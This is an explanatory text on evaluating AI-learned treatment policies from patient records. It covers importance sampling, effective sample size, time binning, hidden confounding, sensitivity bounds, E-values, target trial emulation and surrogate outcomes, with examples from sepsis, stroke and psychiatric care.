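The method gets its name because, with enough overlap and enough records, its estimate approaches the true value if either the choice probabilities or the outcome model is correct. If both are wrong, the estimate can be biased. Its variance is lower than that of importance sampling when the model predicts well, because the weights multiply only the model's errors. But with 24 patients and a yes-or-no outcome, the last correction alone is uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the model hasn't helped much.

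### The AI Clinician

Researchers have tested these methods mainly on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because intensive-care records are detailed and the outcome is known soon. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses are uncertain. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Their program chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours.

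Using weighted importance sampling, Komorowski's team estimated that the AI Clinician's policy had a higher value than the doctors' policy. In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations.

That second finding is weak evidence. Suppose 80 moderately ill patients get a low dose and 10% of them die, while 20 very ill patients get a high dose and 50% die. If a program recommends the low dose for everyone, mortality will be 10% among patients whose doses matched its advice and 50% among the rest. Yet following its advice could kill many of the very ill patients, who got a high dose because they needed one.

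Estimating the policy's value involved far more than five decisions, since a patient's record in this line of research runs for up to 72 hours, or 18 steps. Even if clinicians chose the recommended dose with probability 0.7 at each step, only 16 in 10,000 full-length records would follow the program throughout.

Jeter and colleagues objected in 2019 that the AI Clinician's four-hour steps could miss rapid changes in a patient's condition, as Sun and Tang (2025) recount in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. In guidelines published the same year, Gottesman and colleagues warned researchers to check overlap and to consider what the records leave out. Simha and colleagues still list the AI Clinician among intensive-care studies that don't fully follow the methods of causal inference.

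Researchers largely kept the set-up anyway. Of the 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, 11 used four-hour steps. Newer algorithms are more cautious, and many avoid or penalise treatments that rarely appear in the records. Trials on patients remained rare. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that learned policies from past data and found three that had tested them prospectively in humans. Another 45 relied entirely on historical records.

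### An effective sample size of 1.9

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, applied the same methods to a language model. They trained a small model to imitate clinicians' doses. At each step it generates eight options, and a separate numerical model picks the one with the best estimated outcome. Language models are usually hard to evaluate this way because free text has no clear choice probabilities, so the team restricted the output to 25 dose combinations and calculated the exact probability of each.

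They tested the policy on 500 patients whose records were not used in training. On their scale, −1 means death and +1 means survival, with later outcomes counting slightly less. The doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for the AI and 0.667 for the clinicians, a difference of 0.214 with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. The FQE estimate was also higher for the AI, at 0.685 compared with 0.567 for the clinicians.

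But the effective sample size was 1.9, and a single patient held two-thirds of the total weight. The team had limited the ratio at each step to between 1/20 and 20, and 47% of the ratios fell outside those limits. Removing the limits barely changed the estimate, which is mildly reassuring, but an effective sample of about two patients is too small to justify such a narrow interval. Resampling the same 500 patients can't show how other patients would have done under the policy.

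Pei and colleagues regard agreement between the doubly robust and FQE estimates as more informative than either alone. However, the doubly robust estimate starts from the same FQE predictions, so the two can share an error. They also disagreed badly about other policies:

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | FQE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −1.50 | 0.40 |
| An older type of learned policy | −0.52 | 0.65 |
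| Clinicians | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Language model with selection | 0.88 | 0.69 |

A value of −1.50 is worse than if every patient had died at once. FQE estimates that random dosing would do tolerably well, which is hard to believe in intensive care. Its estimate also seems inaccurate for the clinicians, whose results the records show directly. With 15.2% mortality and about ten steps per patient, their true average should be roughly 0.64, so FQE's estimate is about 0.07 too low. That error is more than half of the AI's estimated advantage of 0.12, although similar errors for both policies would partly cancel.

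Other kinds of model have these problems too. A simple numerical model trained only to copy the clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.5, because small departures from the estimated behaviour policy compound over the steps. Pei and colleagues also cite a 2024 study with an effective sample size of 3.3 from 2,531 admissions.

At a second hospital, with 571 patients, the team improved overlap by blending each AI policy with the clinicians' own choices. They required the effective sample size to be at least 10% of the patients used to set the blend, and they let no patient hold more than 10% of the weight. The AI's estimated advantage shrank to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. This estimate is easier to believe, but it describes a policy that is partly the clinicians' own, and its interval includes zero.

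### Covariate balance over time

Correct weights should make treated patients resemble the whole population. In the sertraline example, 60 mild and 20 severe patients took the drug. After weighting, they count as 100 mild and 100 severe, the same mix as the clinic's patients overall. Analysts call this match covariate balance and can check it without looking at outcomes. If the weighted groups still differ, either the choice probabilities are wrong or the sample is too small to tell whether they are. The estimate can still be wrong even when the groups match on every recorded feature.

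*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) ran this check on sepsis data prepared in the AI Clinician's format. Comparable studies hadn't modelled clinicians' choice probabilities, so the team built its own models. On test data, weighting made patients with different treatment sequences more alike for only the first two time steps. With 25 options per step, there are 625 possible sequences after two steps and 15,625 after three, so hardly any patients share a sequence. When the team considered only fluid doses, which had five options, balance improved for the first four steps.

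Analysts often limit extreme weights by capping them or, as in weighted importance sampling, dividing them by their sum. Both adjustments made the problem harder to see because balance appeared to improve throughout the record. Spear and colleagues show that this apparent improvement is misleading. Once every weight in a long record reaches the cap, all the weights are equal, so the analyst is again comparing unweighted patients. Dividing by the sum has a similar effect when only one or two patients share a sequence.

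They conclude that either the existing sepsis studies carry a high risk of bias or the usual balance checks don't work over so many steps. Neither possibility gives much support to claims that a learned policy beats doctors over 18 decisions.

### Timing errors

Intensive-care staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most learning algorithms are designed for regular time steps. Researchers therefore group the records into fixed intervals, which is called binning. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, 43 of which used binned data.

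Binning records into time intervals can make cause and effect appear reversed. Suppose a nurse records a high glucose level at 10:40 and a doctor raises the insulin dose at 10:50. If the patient's state and the treatment were taken from the same interval, the state could include readings from after the decision. The recommended remedy is to take the state from the previous interval, which in this example ends at 8:00. But the 10:40 reading then counts as coming after the dose change, so insulin appears to raise glucose.

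Frost and colleagues looked for such cases in the records of intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same interval, binning reversed their apparent order in more than 70% of pairs. Averaging within intervals also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

They measured the consequences in a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients, where the true value of a policy is known. They generated records with irregular gaps between decisions, trained three algorithms on raw and binned versions of those records, and then ran the learned policies in the simulator. Every policy trained on four-hour bins did worse than the simulated clinician who had produced the data. FQE on binned data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, while its predictions on the raw data were reasonably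 accurate.

This finding is serious because the estimator worked when its data were sound, and no one could have detected the error from the binned data alone. The size of the effect may differ in hospitals, because decision times in the simulator were random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, and the virtual patients had fewer measurements than real ones.

Shorter intervals reduce the distortion but increase the number of ratios to multiply. An 80-hour record has 20 four-hour steps but 80 one-hour steps. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same sepsis patients. Policies learned with one- or two-hour steps did best overall when the behaviour policy stayed fixed throughout training and evaluation, but the ranking changed when the training set-up did. So that enough records would contribute to the estimates, Sun and Tang limited the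 weights and mixed 10% of the clinicians' choices into each policy before evaluating it. A better score for shorter steps is therefore suggestive at most. Frost's team suggests keeping the natural times of decisions and using algorithms that allow for unequal gaps between them.

Coarse categories can distort estimates as much as coarse time steps. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves that merging different patient histories into one category is harmless only if their evaluation weights are the same for each treatment that matters. In the sertraline example, mild patients have a weight of 1.67 and severe patients a weight of 5. If a hospital removes severity from the data before sharing them, analysts will get 50%, which is wrong, even with a million records. They may still be able to compare two policies that agree on how to treat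 all the merged patients, because those patients contribute nothing to the difference.

### Depression and schizophrenia records

Psychiatric treatment involves far fewer decisions than intensive care, which greatly improves overlap. A doctor might choose an antidepressant once and reconsider two months later. If the doctor has a 0.3 probability of choosing the policy's treatment at each of these two decisions, about 900 of 10,000 records follow the policy throughout. If 40% of those patients remit, weighted importance sampling estimates the policy's remission rate to within about three percentage points. That is just precise enough to detect a four-point difference between the policy and current practice, provided the choice probabilities are right.

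Some psychiatric data also come from trials that randomised treatment at several stages, so analysts know part of the behaviour policy and need not estimate it. The best-known example in depression is STAR\*D. But STAR\*D randomised patients only among the options they were willing to accept, and patients' preferences largely decided whether they switched drugs or added one. Schulte and colleagues used STAR\*D data to learn a rule for making that choice. Evaluating the rule requires a model of which patients preferred to switch, and randomisation does little to prevent bias if that model is wrong.

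Long gaps between visits make the recorded state less informative. In the sepsis studies, analysts often fill in a missing measurement with the last known value, which may be a few hours old. In a depression record, a PHQ-9 score carried forward this way may be two months old, and the patient may have stopped the drug or lost a job since. Timing errors can occur in depression records too. If a patient phones because she is getting worse and the doctor changes her drug that day, a monthly summary could count the bad score that prompted the change as a result of the new drug.

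Missing scores are a particular problem for FQE because it needs a state at every decision. Susan Shortreed and colleagues faced this problem in 2011 when they applied reinforcement learning to CATIE, a large American trial of antipsychotics for schizophrenia. They used multiple imputation to fill in the missing scores before estimating which sequence of drugs worked best. As in ordinary trials, this method assumes that the recorded data explain why scores are missing.

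When patients leave care, their records stop. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, worked out when this matters. If the recorded history explains who leaves, an FQE-type estimator that uses only the observed steps still approaches the right answer. If leaving depends on how the patient is doing after the last recorded visit, the estimate can be biased.

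They correct for this with another set of weights. Each observed step counts 1/(1 − λ) times, where λ is the probability that a patient with that treatment and result would have left before the result was recorded. If half of the patients who recover don't come back to report it, each recorded recovery counts twice. The method also works with FQE, with the weights applied to the model's errors during fitting.

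In a simulation in which patients who did well were more likely to leave, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.61 with 1,000 patients, and the weights reduced the error to 0.02. The uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 500 patients and 82% with 1,000, because more data narrowed the interval around a biased estimate.

Wang and colleagues also removed steps from 4,490 complete sepsis records using a rule they had designed, so they could compare their estimates with those from the full data. The estimated value of the clinicians' policy was 1.08 with the full data, 0.50 with the reduced data and 0.99 after correction for the missing steps. Without correction, the values of three learned policies fell by similar amounts and their order stayed the same. Dropout may therefore distort comparisons between policies less than it distorts the values themselves,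 but this is less likely when patients stop one drug because of nausea and another because they have recovered.

λ is hard to estimate because it depends on results that nobody saw. The method needs a shadow variable, which predicts the unseen result but, once that result is taken into account, has no further influence on whether the patient leaves. For sepsis, Wang's team used the patient's previous score on a scale of consciousness. In depression, an earlier PHQ-9 score is the obvious candidate but may not meet the second condition, because a patient who has been disappointed for two months may give up sooner than one who has just started to feel bad, even if both would score 15 today.

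## Hidden confounding in patient records

Estimates from past records can be badly wrong if the records leave out a reason for choosing a treatment that also affects the outcome. Suppose two antidepressants, A and B, work equally well. Half of a clinic's patients are severely depressed, and 20% of them remit on either drug, compared with 60% of the milder cases. The doctors prefer A for severe depression, so 80% of the patients on A are severe, but only 20% of those on B. The remission rates are then

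A: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%

B: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 52%

If nobody recorded severity, B's remission rate looks 24 percentage points higher than A's, and an AI system trained on these records would recommend B for everyone. But if all the clinic's patients took the same drug, 40% would remit, whether that drug was A or B.

When doctors choose treatments based on how sick patients are, differences in outcomes can reflect severity as well as the effect of treatment. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. If severity were in the records, importance weights would correct the error. Without it, patients who received the same treatment and have otherwise identical records get the same weight, however sick they were.

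*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports a likely case of hidden confounding in a Korean stroke registry. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, the rate of new strokes was one percentage point higher in those who went home on anticoagulants than in those who did not, even after adjustment for recorded characteristics. Anticoagulants prevent strokes in such patients, so the drugs are unlikely to have caused the difference. The treated patients had arrived with more severe strokes, and the untreated group of 527 was too small for a reliable comparison.

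### What the records leave out

Psychiatric records have many gaps of this kind. A doctor who suspects suicidal intent may avoid tricyclic antidepressants, which are dangerous in overdose, and write down only "low mood". A patient may have taken two drugs without success under another doctor, which makes her less likely to recover on the third and more likely to be prescribed an unusual one. Another may refuse any drug that could cause weight gain, or take the tablets reluctantly because she wanted therapy. The clinician also forms an impression from slow speech or a neglected appearance. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, note that clinicians use what they see and hear but typically don't record it.

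These gaps can also make a drug look better than it is, for example if doctors save it for patients who seem likely to take it reliably.

Very large databases also have hidden confounding. *Real-world effects of antidepressants for depressive disorder in primary care* covers 673,177 people in the UK. After adjustment for recorded characteristics, tricyclics, mirtazapine and trazodone did worse than fluoxetine on most outcomes. Doctors often choose mirtazapine or trazodone for patients who sleep badly, so part of the difference may come from the patients rather than the drugs.

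### Sensitivity bounds

Analysts can't rule out a hidden cause, but they can work out how strong one would have to be to change the conclusion. They set a limit, Γ, on how far hidden causes may shift a patient's odds of getting a treatment:

1/Γ ≤ (odds given the record and the hidden cause) / (odds given the record alone) ≤ Γ

A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding. With a Γ of 2, a patient whose record suggests a 50% chance of getting drug B could have had a true chance anywhere from 33% to 67%. Her importance weight is 1 divided by that chance, so it lies between 1.5 and 3 instead of exactly 2.

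To find the worst case for B, the analyst gives the lowest permitted weight to patients who remitted and higher weights to patients who didn't, while keeping the average weight at 2. In the example, 52% of the patients on B remitted. If each of them has a weight of 1.5, the remission rate with everyone on B would be 0.52 × 1.5 / 2 = 39%. To find the best case, the analyst gives the higher weights to the patients who remitted.

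| Limit on the shift in odds (Γ) | Remission if everyone took A | Remission if everyone took B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 23–35% | 43–60% |
| 2 | 21–42% | 39–64% |
| 4 | 18–55% | 33–70% |

The ranges first touch at a Γ of about 1.9, which statisticians call the design sensitivity. Beyond that, the records no longer show that B is better. The doctors in the example had a much stronger preference, giving a severe patient a 20% chance of getting B and a mild one an 80% chance, which shifts the odds by a factor of four in each direction. A factor of 1.9 is enough to make the ranges touch because the worst case allows a hidden cause that predicts remission perfectly, which severity does not.

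Γ can't be estimated from the data. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves the choice to policymakers' prior beliefs, and Namkoong's team recommends asking the doctors who made the decisions. Analysts can also leave out a recorded confounder, such as the first PHQ-9 score, and measure how much it shifts the odds of treatment. They also need to check which definition of Γ is being used, because the values differ. The formula above follows Kallus and Zhou, in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, and compares a patient with the average for patients with the same record. Namkoong and colleagues compare two patients with the same record, so the preference in the example gives a Γ of 4 under the first definition and 16 under the second.

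Bounds can also be used to decide when an AI system should give no advice. Gutman and colleagues suggest withholding a recommendation from any patient whose range of possible effects includes both benefit and harm.

### More decisions, wider bounds

When treatment involves several decisions, the weights multiply, and so do their possible errors. If hidden causes can make each weight wrong by a factor of 1.5, the product can be wrong by a factor of 2.25 after two decisions and 7.6 after five. After the 18 decisions in a full-length sepsis record, the factor is almost 1,500.

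Namkoong and colleagues use an extreme example in which treatment does nothing. Half of the patients will recover either way, and doctors have an unrecorded hunch about who they are. At each decision, doctors treat 59% of the patients who will recover and 41% of the rest, which makes the odds of treatment twice as high for the first group. Among patients treated at every decision, 59% recover with one decision, 85% with five and 97% with ten. Standard methods would attribute these recovery rates to the treatment, however many records were available.

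To get useful bounds, Namkoong's team assumes that hidden causes affect only one decision. They tested their method in a sepsis simulator with five decisions, where unrecorded illnesses influenced only whether patients got antibiotics on arrival. The simulated confounding had a strength of Γ = 5, and the method still showed that early antibiotics were better for any Γ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which multiplied or divided by Γ, stopped being informative at Γ = 1.75.

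Their other simulation is closer to psychiatry. Children with autism who speak very little start with either language therapy or a speech device, and after 12 weeks clinicians decide whether to add a device for those who began with therapy. Devices are scarce, so clinicians tend to give them to the children they expect to benefit, for reasons they don't record. Standard estimates made it look better to start with therapy and add a device for slow responders, but using the device throughout was better. A Γ of 2 was enough to show that confounding could explain the whole apparent advantage.

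The one-decision assumption might hold in a depression service that follows a fixed protocol after the first prescription, but it does not hold in ordinary psychiatric care, where the doctor's impression influences each new choice. A result must still pass the one-decision test, because a result that fails it would also fail a test that allows confounding at every visit.

Kallus and Zhou allow hidden causes at every decision but assume that these causes are memoryless, as they would be if, for example, each were drawn at random, independently of earlier causes and treatments. They warn that without some such assumption, analysts may have to be "exponentially conservative". The assumption is hard to defend in depression, where treatment resistance can last for years and earlier treatment can change suicidal intent. Kallus and Zhou demonstrated the method on small artificial problems, including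 a nine-square grid, and recommend using it to decide whether to collect more data or run a trial, not as a replacement for either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes another version, which works backwards through the decisions as FQE does but subtracts a penalty for the worst hidden cause at each step.

### E-values

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, condenses a sensitivity analysis into one number. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

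E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A hidden cause could explain the whole result if it were at least E times as common in one treatment group as in the other and also multiplied the chance of the outcome by at least E, where E is the E-value. In the example with two equally good drugs, the risk ratio is 52/28 = 1.86, which gives an E-value of 3.1.

In the example, severity alone was enough to produce the entire difference. Mild depression was four times as common among patients on B as among those on A, and it tripled the chance of remission. If a hidden cause is *a* times as common in one group and multiplies the chance of the outcome by *b*, the largest risk ratio it can create is *ab*/(*a* + *b* − 1). With 4 and 3, this comes to 2, more than the 1.86 observed. An E-value therefore has to be judged against the causes that doctors are known to act on, some of which are very strong in psychiatry.

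### A stroke policy that lost its advantage

Rhee's main analysis used 44,894 stroke patients treated at 20 South Korean hospitals after a guideline change in 2018. A learned policy chose among six drug strategies for preventing another stroke, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. It based its choices on 421 recorded features. The outcome was the patient's score at three months on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

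Importance sampling was useless here because the effective sample size was 94 patients and the largest weight was nearly 10¹⁵. Rhee therefore used FQE to compare the AI's policy with the physicians'. The conventional reward combined the Rankin score with a penalty for death and a small bonus for near-complete recovery. A second reward added a penalty for clear worsening in the first 72 hours. With the second reward, the AI's estimated advantage was +0.0101 (p = 0.0002). This gain was tiny, since one Rankin point is worth 0.167 on this scale, but it looked statistically solid.

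Rhee then removed baseline prognosis from the reward. One model predicted each patient's Rankin score from baseline data, and another predicted early worsening. Rhee subtracted both predictions, which left a reward for patients who did better than expected. The AI's advantage fell to +0.0025 (p = 0.291).

| Reward | AI's estimated advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
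| With penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Same, prognosis removed from Rankin score only | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Same, prognosis removed from both parts | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
| One-year Rankin score | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
| One-year Rankin score, prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

The one-year results come from 35,744 patients with longer follow-up. Raw Rankin scores largely reflect how ill patients were on arrival, and sicker patients get more intensive treatment, so FQE estimates can include the effect of severity as a benefit of the AI's choices. Rhee calls this problem reward-embedded confounding.

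This explanation is incomplete, because subtracting baseline prognosis can't change the true difference between two policies. If f(X) is the prognosis predicted from baseline data, then

[V(AI) − E f(X)] − [V(physicians) − E f(X)] = V(AI) − V(physicians)

An exact estimator would give the same difference between the two policies with or without subtracting predicted prognosis from the outcomes, because the patients are the same under both policies and no treatment can change how ill they were on arrival. Even a hidden cause would bias both estimates equally, provided the estimator had all the features used to predict prognosis.

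Part of the drop may have simpler causes. The adjusted reward also left out the death penalty and the recovery bonus, and Rhee seems to have trained a new policy for each reward, so the estimates may describe different policies. The one-year rewards differ only in what Rhee subtracted, so they avoid the first problem, but their estimates may still describe different policies.

A simpler analysis of statins avoids both. Rhee fitted one outcome model to patients who went home on statins and another to those who didn't, then compared their predictions. Subtracting baseline prognosis reduced the estimated benefit of statins from 0.0355 to 0.0088, although the patients, treatments and scale were the same. The models used almost the same features that had predicted prognosis, so at least one of the two figures must contain a large estimation error.

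FQE can go wrong in the same way. Severity affects Rankin scores far more than the choice of drug does, so a model that fits severity slightly wrong can attribute some of severity's effect to treatment. Rhee is probably right that severity distorted the first estimates, but severity was in the records, so a better fit would have removed the distortion without changing the reward. The adjusted figures may also be wrong. Rhee's appendix doesn't make it entirely clear whether the "baseline" predictors included disability at discharge and length of stay, which treatment can affect. If they did, the subtraction may have removed some real benefit.

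Rhee also gives the +0.0101 result an E-value that would rise with more data even if the effect stayed the same size. Rhee divided the estimated gain by its standard error, which shrinks as data are added, and used the exponential of the result as the risk ratio. The reported E-value of 18.4 seems to make hidden confounding an implausible explanation. The figure varied from 18 to 302, depending on how many of the 15 overlapping model fits Rhee counted as independent.

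Rhee acknowledges that this conversion is non-standard and probably gives values that are too high. A common conversion for average scores multiplies the difference, measured in standard deviations, by 0.91 and uses the exponential of the result as the risk ratio. The gain of 0.0101 corresponds to about 0.06 Rankin points, and the standard deviation was 1.7. The E-value would then be roughly 1.2, so a weak hidden confounder could have produced the entire advantage.

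Subtracting baseline prognosis is an easy and useful check, because an estimate that changes when it shouldn't is unreliable. But the check can't detect causes that are missing from the records.

### Designing the analysis like a trial

Target trial emulation removes some errors caused by the design of a records study. *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* describes how analysts first write the protocol of a randomised trial that would answer the question, including who is eligible, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts and ends, and how to analyse the outcome. They then follow that protocol as closely as the records allow.

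The start of follow-up is a common source of error. If a study counts patients as treated only after they have taken a drug for three months, the treated group excludes everyone who got worse and stopped in the first few weeks. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Swedish registry study of when to start dialysis. The study's target trial emulation matched the randomised trial's finding on mortality, whereas conventional analyses with timing errors reversed it.

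*Comparative cardiometabolic safety and effectiveness of aripiprazole* applies the approach to severe mental illness. The imagined trial randomises patients in UK primary care to one of four antipsychotics and follows them for two years. In the emulation, follow-up starts at the first prescription. The team registered its protocol before looking at the outcomes, so it could not pick the analysis with the most attractive result.

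Gutman and colleagues adapt the idea to AI advice. Developers specify a single decision at a specific time and use only information available before it. They also ask clinicians what they consider when making that decision, then check the resulting list of possible confounders against the records. If suicidal intent is on the list but not in the data, the emulation will still be confounded, even if its protocol is good.

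### Negative controls, instruments and proxies

A negative control is an outcome that the treatment can't affect. If patients on drug A had more hospital admissions than patients on drug B in the year before they started treatment, the drugs can't be the reason, so the groups must have differed before treatment. Comparing groups this way is useful only if the hidden causes of the control outcome also affect the outcome of interest. For example, equal rates of broken bones would be little evidence that the groups had similar levels of suicidal intent.

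An instrument is something that influences the choice of treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Prescriber preference is a common candidate because some doctors usually start patients on sertraline and others on escitalopram. Suppose one group of doctors gives drug A to 70% of patients and another gives it to 30%, and their patients' remission rates are 41% and 39%. The two-point difference comes from the 40% of patients whose drug depends on which doctor they see. For them, the estimated effect of A is 2/0.4 = 5 points. Dividing by 0.4 also makes the uncertainty 2.5 times larger.

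This estimate is valid only if the doctors see similar patients and don't differ in other ways that affect recovery. A psychiatrist who prefers one drug may also offer more therapy or attract harder cases. Rhee tried each hospital's rate of anticoagulant prescribing as an instrument. The rate strongly predicted treatment, but 10 of 28 checks showed imbalances between patients, so Rhee did not interpret the result as an effect of the drugs.

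Proximal methods use two proxies, or imperfect measures, of a hidden cause. The first may be related to the choice of drug but must not affect the outcome directly. The second may be related to the outcome, but the drug must not affect it. For unrecorded severity, the first might be the urgency of the referral and the second the patient's sick leave in the previous year. If patients with urgent referrals took more sick leave than otherwise similar patients, the analyst can use that link to estimate the effect of severity and remove it. Kallus and Zhou point out that one such method in effect needs a proxy for every hidden cause. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning*, add that the mathematical assumptions are hard to verify in practice.

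Their own method is meant to infer the hidden causes from patterns in the data. It assumes that each cause is either fixed for a patient, such as education, or shared by all patients at a given time, such as a holiday. This leaves few enough unknowns to estimate from long records, but it excludes any cause that changes differently in different patients, such as a suicidal crisis in week five.

### Choosing a less confounded outcome

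Most remedies for hidden confounding adjust the comparison between patients and keep the outcome measure fixed. *Learning Causally Predictable Outcomes from Psychiatric Longitudinal Data* (Strobl, 2025) changes the outcome measure instead. Its method, DEBIAS, weights each item on a symptom scale at zero or more, looking for a total score that hidden causes don't distort.

It relies on the idea that the direct effects of most psychiatric drugs wear off. Suppose a patient took one antidepressant two years ago and takes another now. Once the analysis accounts for the current drug and other recorded data, the old one should no longer predict her symptoms. If it does, a hidden cause probably influenced both the old prescription and the symptoms, and it may well have influenced the current prescription too. DEBIAS therefore searches for weights that maximise

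correlation with current treatment − λ × (correlation with past treatment)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Strobl tested DEBIAS on data from two randomised trials, one with 323 depressed adolescents and the other with 664 adults with schizophrenia. To create a known bias, Strobl added an artificial hidden cause to past treatment, current treatment and a random selection of symptom items. In both datasets, DEBIAS put less weight on the contaminated items than the competing methods did.

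The test favoured the method because the artificial cause left many items untouched, including 5 to 15 of the 30 in the schizophrenia data. Real severity probably affects nearly every symptom of depression, which would leave no unconfounded score to find. DEBIAS also accepts a score when its link with past treatment is not statistically significant, and a few hundred patients may be too few to reveal a moderate link. Strobl acknowledges that the method captures only linear relationships and that psychotherapy may have lasting effects, which would violate the method's main assumption. Even if the score is unconfounded, a benefit on a few selected symptoms may not mean that more patients recover.

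### Agreement with randomised trials

Researchers can't measure hidden confounding directly, but they can compare emulations with randomised trials of the same question. Wang and colleagues collected 106 such pairs from 49 studies. The paired results had a correlation of 0.58, and 79% of pairs agreed, meaning that their results differed by no more than chance could explain. In the 62 pairs where the emulation followed the trial's design closely, the correlation was 0.83 and 87% agreed.

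This is encouraging for well-designed studies, but the agreement figure is based on a lenient standard, because two imprecise estimates can differ greatly and still count as agreeing. The trials had also finished before the emulations began, so the analysts could have known what answer to expect. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Hemkens and colleagues on 16 comparisons in which the observational study came first, and those studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment. An analyst evaluating a new AI policy likewise has no trial result to consult.

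Observational studies can agree closely with randomised trials on average and still be far off in individual comparisons. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* examined 29 reviews of drug research and found a median ratio of 0.92 between observational and randomised estimates, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet in 17.6% of comparisons, the two estimates pointed in opposite directions and the difference was statistically significant.

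Trials of depression treatments are harder to emulate than most of the trials in these comparisons. Two-fifths of Wang and colleagues' pairs concerned heart disease, and their breakdown by field lists no psychiatric trials. Agreement was worse for treatments with delayed effects, and antidepressants also take time to work. A large part of the evidence comes from RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that emulated 32 trials using American insurance claims. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, the project picked trials whose treatments and main outcomes could be measured in such data. Claims record hospital stays well but seldom contain a score from the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire.

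Few studies in psychiatry compare observational with randomised results. *The importance of incorporation of real-world evidence into the guidelines* describes a 2024 search on antipsychotics that found only two relevant analyses. One, *A meta-analysis of effectiveness of real-world studies of antipsychotics in schizophrenia* (Katona, Bitter and Czobor, 2021), used 88,148 patient records, but its main outcome was stopping treatment for any reason, not symptoms. Another publication compared olanzapine with a few other antipsychotics and found no significant differences between observational and randomised results.

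Even an emulation that agrees well with its trial may be too imprecise for choosing between antidepressants. The emulation came within 20% of the trial's estimate in 59% of Wang and colleagues' pairs. The four-point difference in remission between escitalopram and sertraline in Kleinerman and colleagues' prototype corresponds to an odds ratio of only 1.18. An error of 20% could erase that difference or make the worse drug look better.

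## Using early or convenient outcomes in place of the ones that matter

Comparing antidepressants takes large samples and months of follow-up, so researchers and companies often judge treatment by a proxy that comes earlier, costs less or is easier to obtain than the outcome that matters. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) describes clinically meaningful outcomes as direct measures of how patients feel, function and survive. In depression, that means lasting remission, being able to work and look after a family, and not dying by suicide.

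| Proxy | What it stands for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement by week two | Lasting remission | Better sleep can lower the score before mood changes |
| Fall in PHQ-9 score | Recovery, including daily functioning | Patients rate themselves, and hope can affect the rating |
| Staying on the drug | Benefits that outweigh side effects | Some drugs are unpleasant to stop |
| Prescription refills | Taking the drug | Pharmacies may refill automatically |
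| App engagement | Getting help from the app | Patients may open it more when they feel worse |
| Patient approval | Good advice | Patients may like advice that agrees with them |

Some proxy outcomes are much closer to the real outcome than others. A PHQ-9 score at six months largely measures how the patient feels, while a score at week two is mainly useful for predicting later outcomes. Whether a patient stays on the drug reflects both its benefits and its side effects. The PETRUSHKA trial, which tested software for choosing antidepressants, used discontinuation as its main endpoint. Agreement with clinicians is a more distant proxy because it doesn't measure any patient outcome.

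### Why correlation is not enough

Patients who improve early are more likely to recover, but a drug that produces more early improvement doesn't necessarily produce more recovery. Suppose 100 patients take the usual antidepressant and 100 similar patients take a sedating one. The sedating drug helps people sleep within days, so more of them count as improved at week two. It also causes weight gain, and many patients stop taking it by the third month.

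| | Usual drug | Sedating drug |
|---|---|---|
| Improved by week two | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| In remission at six months, among early improvers | 28 of 40 (70%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| In remission at six months, among the rest | 18 of 60 (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All in remission at six months | 46 | 38 |

On both drugs, patients who improve early do much better than the rest. Yet the sedating drug produces 20 more early improvers and eight fewer remissions than the other drug. *Criteria for surrogate end points* named this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the proxy and the proxy has a positive effect on the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The paper shows that this can happen even with proxies that meet several of the standard statistical definitions of a surrogate.

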